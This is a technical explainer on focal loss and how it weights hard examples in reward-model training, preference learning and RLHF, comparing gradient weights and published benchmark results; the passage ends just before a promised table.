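# Focal-loss weighting of hard examples in preference learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback

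## What is focal loss, and how does preference training already weight its examples?

Focal loss is a loss function for training classifiers. A loss function gives each prediction a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total. Focal loss multiplies the standard loss by a factor that approaches zero as the model's probability for the correct label approaches one, so examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence contribute very little. Lin, Goyal and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) for locating objects in photographs.

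Researchers have since tried the idea on language models in preference learning, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. They have also used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns such judgements into a reward and trains the language model to get more of it. Some keep the original factor, which is appealing because training on examples the model has already mastered seems wasteful. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the factor, so that hard examples count for less. The factor solved a specific problem in object detection, however, and preference training already weights its examples unequally without it.

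### The problem in object detection

An object detector finds and labels the objects in an image. The most accurate detectors of 2017 worked in two stages. The first narrowed the candidate regions to one or two thousand, and the second classified those, usually training on batches with a fixed ratio, such as one object region to three background regions. A one-stage detector skips the selection and classifies a dense grid of regions in a single pass, which is simpler and faster. Lin and colleagues wrote that this grid has about 100,000 regions per image, only a few of which contain an object, and gave 1:1000 as an example of the resulting imbalance between object and background regions.

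The standard loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label (all logarithms here are natural). If a detector labels 1,000 background regions correctly with p = 0.99, each has a loss of about 0.01, and together they add up to about 10. One object region that the detector gets badly wrong, with p = 0.1, has a loss of 2.3. So about four fifths of the total loss comes from background that the detector already labels correctly. Lin and colleagues argued that this imbalance was the main reason one-stage detectors were less accurate than two-stage detectors.

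Their remedy was to multiply the loss by a power of the model's error:

focal loss = −(1−p)^γ log p

The exponent γ, called the focusing parameter, sets how strongly the factor reduces the loss, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss. In the example, γ = 2 reduces the total loss of the 1,000 background regions from 10 to about 0.001, while the object region's loss falls only from 2.3 to 1.87. At this γ, the factor divides the loss by 100 at p = 0.9 and by 1,000 at p ≈ 0.968, but by at most four when p is below 0.5.

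Lin and colleagues also used a second weight, α, to correct for the rarity of objects. It multiplies the loss of every object region by α and of every background region by 1−α, regardless of difficulty. With plain cross-entropy the best α was 0.75, which favours the objects, but with γ = 2 it was 0.25, which favours the background. The objects no longer needed extra weight because the focal factor had already removed the easy background from the total loss.

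The key ablation trained one network (a ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid) on the standard detection benchmark COCO and scored it by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. Cross-entropy with its best class weight α reached 31.1. Focal loss reached 32.9 at γ = 0.5, 33.7 at γ = 1, 34.0 at γ = 2 and 32.2 at γ = 5. The usual setting of γ = 2 was therefore chosen empirically, and γ = 1 does nearly as well. Lin and colleagues searched for the best α at each γ, so a badly tuned class weight does not explain the 2.9-point gain over cross-entropy. They also compared focal loss with online hard example mining, which trains only on the highest-loss regions. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0 and the best mining variant 32.8.

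Some of the progress came from initialization, though. The first attempt with plain cross-entropy diverged, but the same loss reached an average precision of 30.2 when the last layer was set so that every region started with about a 1% probability of being an object.

Another analysis by Lin and colleagues is directly relevant to what happened when other fields adopted the idea. They took a trained detector, sampled about ten million background windows and a hundred thousand object windows, and measured how the loss was distributed over them at different values of γ. For object windows, γ made little difference, and the hardest fifth accounted for roughly half of the loss at every setting. For background windows, it made a large difference, and at γ = 2 a small fraction of them supplied the vast majority of the loss. The factor's main effect was therefore to shrink the contribution of the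 very many easy background windows.

Computer vision researchers still use it for that purpose. *FogTTA* (2026), on detecting objects in fog, trains its detector with focal loss to counter the same foreground–background imbalance, and *SAM3-LoRA* (2026), on segmenting cracks and other structural defects, keeps the 2017 values of α = 0.25 and γ = 2. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of objects behind them. Ordinary cross-entropy worked well on a roughly balanced set of simulated images, but it began to underperform when the team retrained on real telescope data, in which lenses are rare, so the team switched to focal loss. This fits the 2017 account, although the images changed along with the balance, so the effect of imbalance can't be isolated.

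### Preference pairs, reward models, DPO and GRPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). The usual way to learn from such pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the standard construction: a language model with a small linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Call the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's the margin, m. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the margin into a probability that the labelled preference holds:

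p = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If the reward model scores both responses equally, p = 0.5. If it scores the rejected response higher, p is below 0.5 and the pair is misranked. The Bradley–Terry loss is −log p, the same cross-entropy loss as before, but applied to a pair of responses instead of an image region. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. In RLHF, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from a frozen reference model.

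*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its method, DPO, scores a response as β times the difference between the response's log-probability under the model being trained and under the reference model, which is the model at the start of training. The margin, the probability p and the loss −log p are then computed as before. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and generates no text during training.

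*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that does not train the language model on preference pairs. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs), and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group average replaces the value model, a second large network that the older PPO algorithm trains to estimate expected reward.

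GRPO has no p for a labelled preference, so the natural measure of difficulty is the success rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct. The method weights prompts by that rate even without a focal factor. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model samples eight answers. If one is correct, it has an advantage of +2.65 and the seven wrong ones have −0.38 each. If seven are correct, they have +0.38 each and the wrong one has −2.65. The absolute advantages add up to 5.3 in both cases, against 8 for a prompt with four correct answers, so the basic method favours prompts of middling difficulty and treats hard and easy ones alike. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts with nearly uniform results. Without that division, the totals would be 1.75 for one or seven correct answers and 4 for four, a wider gap. When all of the samples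 are correct, or none are, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) dealt with this by holding samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer until there were enough for a full batch.

### The weight in the ordinary loss

How hard does one preference pair push on the model? The gradient weight answers this: it is the size of the derivative of the pair's loss with respect to its margin. For the Bradley–Terry loss the derivation takes two steps. The derivative of −log p with respect to p is −1/p. The derivative of p = σ(m) with respect to m is p(1−p). Multiplying them gives −(1−p). The minus sign means that training raises the margin, and the gradient weight is

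1 − p

A pair that the model ranks correctly with p = 0.9 therefore has a weight of 0.1, a tie at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.5, and a misranked pair at p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.9. The weight rises towards 1 as the ranking gets worse.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) correctly calls this weighting "a form of implicit hard-example mining", but wrongly states that the gradient is largest for pairs with similar scores. Those pairs get a weight of about one half, and clearly misranked pairs get up to twice that.

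DPO inherits the same weight. Lambert derives its gradient as β(1−p) times a direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that a version without the weight can cause the language model to degenerate. Adding a focal factor to preference training therefore strengthens an existing emphasis on hard pairs.

How much the model's parameters change depends on more than the push on the margin. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) splits the full gradient of a reward model into two factors, the prediction error 1−p and the sensitivity of the margin to the parameters. The sensitivity depends on the distance between the network's final-layer representations of the two responses. For the linear scoring layer, the size of the gradient is exactly the error times that distance. For the rest of the network,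 the distance sets an upper bound, under a smoothness assumption.

If two responses are nearly identical, their gradients almost cancel, and the pair produces a weak update even when the model misranks it. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same error, the gradient within each group still grew steadily with the distance between the two responses' representations. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients on average. Many of those pairs differ by a single logical error, such as a small bug in one of two programs. So ordinary training always gives misranked pairs the largest gradients with respect to the margin, but not always with respect to the model's parameters. A focal factor does not correct this, since it depends only on p. Xie and colleagues instead divided each pair's loss by its representation distance, and reported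 gains of more than 5% on the reasoning category.

### The weight with a focal factor

Focal loss can be applied to preference pairs without new mathematics. *AdaJudge* (2026), a reward-modelling method, trains with a "Focal Bradley–Terry" objective built on −(1−p)^γ log p, where p is computed from the score difference divided by a temperature. It also multiplies each pair's loss by the square root of the strength of the stated preference and adds a regularising term.

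The gradient weight follows from the product rule, because p now appears in both the factor and the logarithm. Differentiating the loss with respect to p gives

γ(1−p)^(γ−1) log p − (1−p)^γ / p

Multiplying by p(1−p) and reversing the sign gives the weight:

(1−p)^γ [ (1−p) − γ p log p ]

Lin and colleagues give the same expression, with the opposite sign, in an appendix. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary weight. The second term arises because raising p also lowers the loss by shrinking the factor, and it is positive because log p is negative.

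With γ = 2 and p = 0.9, the factor is 0.01 and the bracketed sum is 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29, so the weight is about 0.003. At p = 0.5, the factor is 0.25 and the sum is 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the weight is about 0.30. At p = 0.1, the factor is 0.81 and the sum is 0.9 + 0.46 = 1.36, so the weight is about 1.10. The table adds two more extreme cases.

| Preference probability p | Margin m | Ordinary weight | Focal weight (γ = 2) | Focal ÷ ordinary |
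|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0029 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.07 |

Focal loss increases the gradient on hard examples, so the usual description that it only shrinks the easy ones is true of the loss but not of the gradient. The focal weight exceeds the ordinary one when p is below about 0.3. It peaks at about 1.13 near p = 0.06, then falls back towards 1 as p approaches 0. This increase is modest, and the reduction on easy pairs is much larger. A pair at p = 0.1 has 9 times the weight of a pair at p = 0.9 under the ordinary loss, and about 380 times under focal loss.

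Focal loss cuts a pair's weight by 40% when the reward model scores its two responses equally. A new reward model scores most pairs close to a tie, so switching to focal loss without changing the learning rate makes the early gradients smaller as well as changing how they are divided among pairs.

Some training code treats a weighting factor as a constant when it computes the gradient, which would change these numbers. The second term disappears and the weight becomes (1−p)^(γ+1), or 0.73 at p = 0.1. No pair then gets more weight than the ordinary loss would give it. Two methods with the same formula would therefore train differently if only one treated the factor as a constant.

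The exact formula isn't essential either. Lin and colleagues tried an alternative that multiplies the classifier's raw score by a constant before applying the ordinary logistic loss, then divides the loss by the same constant. With a constant of 4, it scored 33.9 AP, compared with 34.0 for focal loss. In preference training, DPO's β and AdaJudge's temperature are already constants of this kind. Adding a focal factor may therefore have some of the same effect as retuning β, so it is important to tune the baseline in any comparison.

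### From image regions to preference pairs

Unlike a detector's training data, preference pairs have no common and rare classes for the class weight α to balance. Every pair carries the same label, that the chosen response is better, and the order of the two responses is only a convention. Preference data also don't normally contain a thousand trivial examples for each informative one.

In the detection example, with 1,000 background regions at p = 0.99 and one object at p = 0.1, the object gets only 8% of the total gradient weight under the ordinary loss and 99.7% under focal loss with γ = 2. If a reward model instead ranks three pairs out of four correctly at p = 0.9 and misranks the fourth at p = 0.1, the misranked pair already holds 75% of the weight under the ordinary loss. The focal factor raises that to 99%, which leaves the other three pairs with almost no influence on training. Real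 pairs spread over the whole range of p, so the true figures would be less stark, but the problem that justified focal loss in 2017, many easy examples outweighing a few hard ones, is mostly absent in preference training.

The labels also differ. People seldom dispute whether a region of a photograph contains a dog, but preference labels record judgements, and a pair may be hard because its label is wrong or because reasonable people disagree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports pairs that even trained annotators could not confidently decide, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates label noise of nearly 50% in the noisiest public dataset it examined. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most disagreement among annotators to causes other than error, such as underspecified tasks and differing tastes in style.

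A preference label can be correct even when the difference in quality is too small to matter. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs of solutions whose true quality is known. In the first pair, one solution is far better, and the model gives the correct order a probability of about 50%. In the second, the solutions are almost equally good, and the model gives the correct order a probability of only 8%. The ordinary weights are 0.5 and 0.92, so the pair with the trivial difference gets nearly twice as much weight. A focal factor with γ = 2 would change the weights to 0.30 and 1.12, increasing the ratio to nearly four.

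Statisticians who expect bad labels normally use a robust loss, such as the Huber loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors on the assumption that many of them are outliers. Lin and colleagues noted that focal loss plays the "opposite" role, because it reduces the weight of examples the model already fits and concentrates training on those it doesn't. That was reasonable for image regions, where a large error usually meant that the detector was wrong, but a large error on a preference pair can equally mean that the label is wrong.

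## Does a focal term make a reward model more accurate?

Shanghai AI Laboratory used a focal factor to train the reward model for InternLM2, a family of open language models it released in 2024. The developers' reason resembled the one from object detection: their preference data contained many easy pairs, and they did not want the reward model to overfit to them. They did not report the size of the imbalance or compare the factor with the ordinary loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made that comparison later that year in *Skywork-Reward* and found no overall gain.

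### How InternLM2 changed the factor

The InternLM2 developers multiplied the ordinary loss, −log p, by

(1 − 2·max(0, p − 1/2))^γ

and set γ to 2 by default. If the model misranks a pair, p is below one half, the maximum is zero and the factor is 1, so the pair keeps its ordinary loss. If the model ranks the pair correctly, the expression simplifies to (2(1−p))^γ. With γ = 2 this is 4(1−p)², exactly four times the factor from object detection. The 2017 factor already cuts the loss to a quarter at a tie, whereas this one equals 1 at a tie and falls to zero as p approaches 1.

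The gradient weight behaves less smoothly than the loss. A misranked pair has the ordinary weight, 1−p, and a correctly ranked pair has four times the 2017 focal weight. These two expressions do not meet at p = 0.5:

| Preference probability p | Ordinary weight | Focal weight (γ = 2) | InternLM2 weight (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0029 | 0.012 |
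| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| just above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| just below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.9 |

So the pairs that the model only just ranks correctly get the most weight. Their weight is more than twice that of pairs it narrowly misranks, and it is also higher than that of the worst misranked pair, which never exceeds 1. The factor reduces a pair's weight only when p is above about 0.69. Early in training, when most pairs are close to a tie, it raises the gradient weights by about 70% on average if the model ranks half of the pairs correctly, whereas the 2017 factor lowers them.

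The jump at one half comes from the derivative of the factor, which is nonzero only for correctly ranked pairs. If the training code treats the factor as a constant, the jump disappears and correctly ranked pairs have weight 4(1−p)³. The published formula doesn't show which version the developers ran.

Either way, a misranked pair never gets more than its ordinary weight, which is a sensible precaution when some labels are wrong. Its share of the total weight still grows, because easy pairs lose most of their weight. With the factor differentiated as written, a pair at p = 0.1 has about 78 times the weight of a pair at p = 0.9. The ratio is 9 under the ordinary loss and about 380 under the 2017 factor.

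The developers also added a separate penalty, which has nothing to do with difficulty. For a response with score s, it is

−(log(s + 5) + log(5 − s))

multiplied by 0.02. The penalty rises without limit as a score approaches −5 or 5, so it confines the scores to that range. The purpose was to spare the developers from retuning PPO each time they trained a new reward model with a different spread of scores.

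None of this shows whether the focal factor helped, because the developers didn't report results for a version without it. They trained on up to 2.4 million pairs from dialogue, writing, summarisation, code and mathematics, with a different standing instruction before the pairs from each domain. Their reward-model ablation removed those instructions. Without them, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model fell from 75.4% to 68.3% on a set of summary comparisons and from 77.2% to 72.1% on a set of mathematics problems.

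The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model's benchmark scores are only weak evidence of whether the focal term improves accuracy. RewardBench has four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (pairs built to mislead), Safety and Reasoning. In the table compiled by Liu and colleagues, the model had the highest Chat score, 98.9, but scored only 76.5 on Chat Hard, where several other models exceeded 80. One would hope for the opposite from a loss that emphasises hard pairs. However, the models also differed in data, size and design, so the pattern can't be attributed to the focal term.

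### The Skywork-Reward comparison

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI trained Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, with each of eight losses on the same set of about 82,000 preference pairs. Their standard recipe was two passes through the data with 128 pairs per batch and a learning rate of one millionth. They scored each model on RewardBench, whose average counts its four categories equally.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
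|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal, InternLM2 factor | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
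| Cross-entropy on each response | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The ordinary loss had the best average. Focal loss scored 0.4 points higher on Chat Hard and Reasoning, the same on Safety and 1.5 points lower on Chat. The InternLM2 factor did about the same, but its score fell slightly more on Chat and barely rose on Chat Hard. This pattern fits the weighting, which should improve accuracy on hard comparisons and reduce it on easy ones, but the gains are tiny. Liu and colleagues reported one score per loss, without repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance.

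The tempered logarithm does roughly the reverse of focal weighting, although the comparison doesn't present it as a contrast. This loss replaces log p with a power of p, controlled by a parameter t that Liu and colleagues set to a negative value. Its gradient weight is p^(1−t)·(1−p), which is the ordinary weight multiplied by a factor that shrinks as p falls. A misranked pair at p = 0.1 gets less than a tenth of its ordinary weight. The scores also moved in the opposite direction from those with focal loss. Chat rose by 0.6 points, to the highest in the table, and Chat Hard fell by 4.0.

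Across the three losses, ordered from least to most emphasis on hard pairs, the Chat Hard score rises from 87.4 to 91.4 to 91.8, while the Chat score falls from 96.4 to 95.8 to 94.3. The ordinary loss seems to capture nearly all the benefit of emphasising hard pairs, and more emphasis mostly lowers accuracy on easy ones. This is a hypothesis more than a finding, because it rests on three runs with unreported values of t and γ, but it fits the fact that the Bradley–Terry loss already gives misranked pairs the largest weight.

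Dividing the margin by a temperature gave the same score as the focal factor on Chat and came within 0.2 points of it on Chat Hard and Reasoning. Lin and colleagues had found the same in object detection, where a rescaled logistic loss matched focal loss almost exactly. If a temperature works as well, there is little reason to prefer the focal factor, which is harder to interpret. But Liu and colleagues don't report the temperature either, so it isn't clear how strong each adjustment was or how thoroughly they tuned it.

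Liu and colleagues had also selected their data in a way that overlaps with what a focal factor does. One source, WildGuardMix, consists of safety prompts, some ordinary and some adversarial (meant to trick the model). An early version of the reward model already ranked most of the ordinary pairs correctly, so they dropped them as uninformative. When they then added the adversarial pairs, general accuracy on their internal validation set fell by more than safety improved. Keeping only the adversarial pairs that the earlier reward model had already ranked correctly improved safety with almost no loss of general accuracy.

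The first step supports the intuition behind focal loss, since discarding mastered pairs reduced training without apparent harm. The second step goes against it, because the pairs the model misranked did the damage, and a focal factor would have given them a larger share of the training signal. Liu and colleagues did not establish why those pairs were harmful. The labels may have been wrong, or the model may have learned a habit from them, such as refusing more often, that hurt its performance elsewhere.

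### Contamination and a misprint

The maintainers of RewardBench told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the training data might overlap with the benchmark's prompts. The loss comparison included these prompts in the training data for all eight losses, so any overlap gave none of them an obvious advantage, but it could have affected their scores by different amounts.

When Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs, about 6% of the total, and retrained with the ordinary loss, the average score rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Chat Hard fell by 1.5 points and Reasoning rose by 2.0. The retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop. They suspected that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that disagreed with those in RewardBench. The average changed by more than twice as much as it did when they switched to focal loss, but they did not compare the losses again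 on the cleaned data.

The choice of training data changed the same 27B model's score by up to eight points, compared with 0.2 for the choice between ordinary and focal loss. The model scored 88.1 when trained on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 on the 378,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues started from, 93.8 on the filtered set, and 96.3 after further filtering to 66,000 pairs. They cautioned that scores this high might reflect overfitting to the benchmark rather than a better reward signal.

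*Skywork-Reward* also misprints the InternLM2 factor; the formula given earlier in this section is the correct one. The printed version subtracts the chosen response's score from itself, which would fix p at 0.5 and make the loss a constant, log 2, so a model could learn nothing from it. A model trained that way could not have scored 93.4, so the mistake is presumably in the text, not the code.

The factor never raises the loss above its ordinary value, so the accompanying description is also misleading when it calls the factor an additional penalty on predictions close to a tie. The factor does make the loss steeper just above a tie, which may be what the description refers to. InternLM2's actual penalty was the separate term that confines the scores. The printed formula omits that term, so the 93.4 appears to measure the factor without it.

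### AdaJudge

*AdaJudge* (2026) is the clearest recent example of a reward model trained with focal loss, though its main idea is a change in architecture. A standard reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the last token. AdaJudge adds a few layers to refine the representations, summarises the response in three ways (last token, average, and a learned weighted average), and uses a small network to weight each summary for a given prompt.

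The developers trained it on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 data set. They used much weaker focusing than the usual γ = 2, setting γ to 0.5 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.9 for Qwen3-4B and 0.7 for Qwen3-8B. With γ = 0.7, a pair at p = 0.1 has about 30 times the weight of a pair at p = 0.9, compared with 9 times under the ordinary loss and 380 times with γ = 2. They set the temperature to 1.3 for Qwen3-4B and 1.2 for the other two models. They don't explain how they chose these values.

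AdaJudge did better than simpler reward models built on the same three language models, but the focal loss can't explain the difference. The simpler models were trained on the same data with the same objective, including the focal loss. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and ignore style, the Qwen3-8B version scored 71.1 and a standard last-token model scored 67.3. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, the scores were 66.0 and 63.1.

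The ablations don't isolate the effect of the focal factor either, because none of them removed it. Removing the refinement layers from the Qwen3-4B version lowered its JudgeBench score from 66.0 to 62.6, and replacing the three summaries with a single one lowered it by a point or more. *AdaJudge* therefore shows that a good reward model can be trained with mild focal weighting, but not whether the ordinary loss would have done as well or better.

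Reward models trained with focal loss can still do badly on hard cases. In RM-Bench's "hard" subset, the better response has a plainer style than the worse one. The last-token models trained with focal loss scored about 35 there, below the 50 expected from guessing. AdaJudge raised this to about 43 with the two Qwen3 models but scored only 21 with Phi-3.5-mini. The Skywork 8B model, trained with the ordinary loss on different data, scored 46.6. These models differ too much for the comparison to show the effect of the loss, but the focal models clearly still tended to score elaborate formatting above correct content.

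### Where class imbalance does exist

Focal loss suits process reward models better than reward models that compare two responses. A process reward model classifies each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, and these two classes can be imbalanced. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled mathematics solutions, are correct, and that existing models classify too many steps as correct.

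This imbalance is still mild compared with object detection, with fewer than three correct steps for each incorrect one rather than a thousand background regions for each object. If a model gave the true label a probability of 0.9 on every correct step and only 0.1 on every incorrect step, ordinary cross-entropy would already give the incorrect steps 77% of the total gradient weight. So the problem that made focal loss necessary in 2017, easy examples outweighing hard ones in the gradient, doesn't carry over here either, although a fixed class weight could still help.

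*TIM-PRM* (2025) presents a process reward model for problems that combine text and images. Most steps in its training data were correct, which could have taught the model to answer "correct" every time. To prevent this, the paper multiplies the loss of every solution containing an error by a constant greater than 1. This constant corresponds to the class weight α in the 2017 detector, not to the focal factor.

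A focal factor would be riskier in a process reward model, because many step labels are estimates. Developers often label a step by having a language model continue from it several times and checking how often it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong step can get a high score because the language model later corrects the error, and a correct step can get a low score because the language model later makes a mistake. If a process reward model judges such steps accurately, its predictions will contradict their labels, and focal loss would then give those steps the most weight. The paper also notes that most existing process reward models use ordinary step-level cross-entropy.

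*Focal Reward* (2026) applies focal weighting to the criteria in a rubric, a checklist for grading responses, when combining them into a reward for reinforcement learning. It reports consistent gains over fixed weights. Because the weights apply to criteria and not to preference pairs, those gains provide little evidence on whether focal loss makes a reward model more accurate.

### What strong reward models use instead

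Most recent reward models use the ordinary loss. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss as part of the standard recipe, and *CRISP* (2026), on judging what is culturally appropriate, trains its two Qwen3 reward models with it. Shanghai AI Laboratory itself seems to have dropped the focal factor. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a later series of the laboratory's reward models in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They first train a model to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model, then fine-tune it on human rankings. They use the Bradley–Terry loss without a focal term in both stages and do not discuss why.

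The strongest evidence that reward models can do without a focal term is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which reports on eight models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss alone on 26 million curated pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and the InternLM2 reward model averaged 67.1. The paper also compares 27-billion-parameter reward models derived from Gemma-2. Those with modified losses all had lower averages than the developers' own earlier model, which used the ordinary loss, though the developers acknowledged that this might not hold for other model families.

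Weighting is still used, but the weights that have caught on come from the annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) introduced a "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the stated preference: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that this worked better than the ordinary loss and better than a version that requires a larger margin for stronger preferences, and used it to train its own 70B reward models. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), INF-ORM, the 70B model with the average of 73.8, used steeper weights of 1, 3 and 10, based on GPT-4o's judgement of how much better the chosen response was.

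Such weights probably counteract a focal factor, because a large difference in quality is usually easier to rank. Suppose a reward model gives p = 0.9 to a pair whose chosen response is much better, and p = 0.5 to a pair whose chosen response is only slightly better. Under the ordinary loss, the slight preference gets five times the weight of the clear one. A focal factor with γ = 2 raises that to about a hundred times. Applying the INF-ORM scale to the ordinary loss instead gives the clear preference twice the weight of the slight one. AdaJudge uses both kinds of weight but doesn't test either separately.

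Some developers go further and remove the closest pairs. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, excluded pairs with equal or nearly equal responses as ambiguous. A focal factor would have given many of those pairs some of the highest weights, since a model can't confidently rank two equally good responses.

Changing what the model predicts may also matter more than reweighting the pairs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares Bradley–Terry training with regression, in which the model learns to predict a numerical rating for each response. Both methods used the same underlying samples with different annotations, except that the preference data left out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart. Regression performed much better across many base models, but earlier work had found little difference between the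 two methods in models of around 70 billion parameters.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and weights the training data to build specialised reward models from mixed sources. It presents reward modelling as an ideal case for this because preference data are noisy and often come from language-model judges. Such a weight can reduce the influence of an unhelpful pair even when the pair is hard for the model, which a focal factor cannot do.

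*Skywork-Reward-V2* concentrates on hard pairs through its choice of data. Its developers tested the current reward model on human-verified pairs, then searched a large unverified pool for similar ones. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each pair the model misranked, and 8(1−p), rounded up, for each pair it ranked correctly. A pair at p = 0.6 therefore brought in four, and a pair at p = 0.9 brought in one. Like a focal factor, this rule depends on 1−p. But language models, guided by human-labelled examples, re-evaluated the retrieved pairs before the reward model trained on them. A hard pair therefore led to more checked data instead of a larger weight on a label that might be wrong.

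## What does a focal term do to the size of the rewards?

Focal loss shrinks the gap between the scores a reward model gives two responses. In an idealised case with γ = 2, the gaps are about 2.7 times smaller than under the ordinary loss, while the rankings stay the same. Reinforcement learning can depend on the size of the gap, but RewardBench and similar tests measure only how often the model ranks two responses correctly.

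### Right ranking, wrong probability

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that, for any value of γ, a classifier that minimises the expected focal loss ranks the classes in their true order of probability, so it still picks the most probable class.

However, the probabilities are wrong. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one. Cross-entropy has this property, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that focal loss lacks it for every γ above zero. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of an input that occurs 100 times in the training data, 80 times with a positive label and 20 with a negative one. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts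 0.8, while focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.627, which the paper gives as 0.62.

This happens because the focal factor changes how much weight each example's gradient gets. As the predicted probability rises, the 80 positive labels become easy examples, and the focal factor reduces their upward push much faster than the ordinary loss does. The 20 negative labels become hard examples and keep nearly all of their downward push, so the two sides balance at a lower probability than under the ordinary loss.

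With many classes, focal loss can make a classifier either overconfident or underconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that it can cause overconfidence when the top probability is low, in some cases with as few as five classes. But if the top predicted probability exceeds one half, the classifier that minimises focal loss is always underconfident. A preference pair has only two options, so the minimiser is underconfident on every pair except exact ties and pairs on which everyone agrees.

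### How much the margin shrinks

Suppose that many people rate the same pair, and a share η of them prefer the response labelled as chosen. Let L(m) be the focal loss at margin m. A rater who prefers the chosen response contributes L(m). A rater who prefers the other response contributes L(−m), because swapping the responses reverses the sign of the margin. The expected loss is

η L(m) + (1−η) L(−m)

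The slope of L at m is −w(m), where w is the gradient weight, so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to m is

−η w(m) + (1−η) w(−m)

At the best margin this equals zero, so

η / (1−η) = w(−m) / w(m)

Taking logarithms gives

log(η/(1−η)) = log w(−m) − log w(m)

The left side is the true margin, the value of m at which p equals η. Under the ordinary loss, w(m) is 1−p and w(−m) is p, so the right side is log(p/(1−p)), which equals m, and the model learns the true margin.

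With focal loss at γ = 2 and η = 0.9, the model settles at a margin of 0.82, while the true margin is log 9, or 2.20. At 0.82, p is 0.694, w(m) is 0.076 and w(−m) is 0.683, so the ratio of w(−m) to w(m) is 9, as the equation requires. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement.

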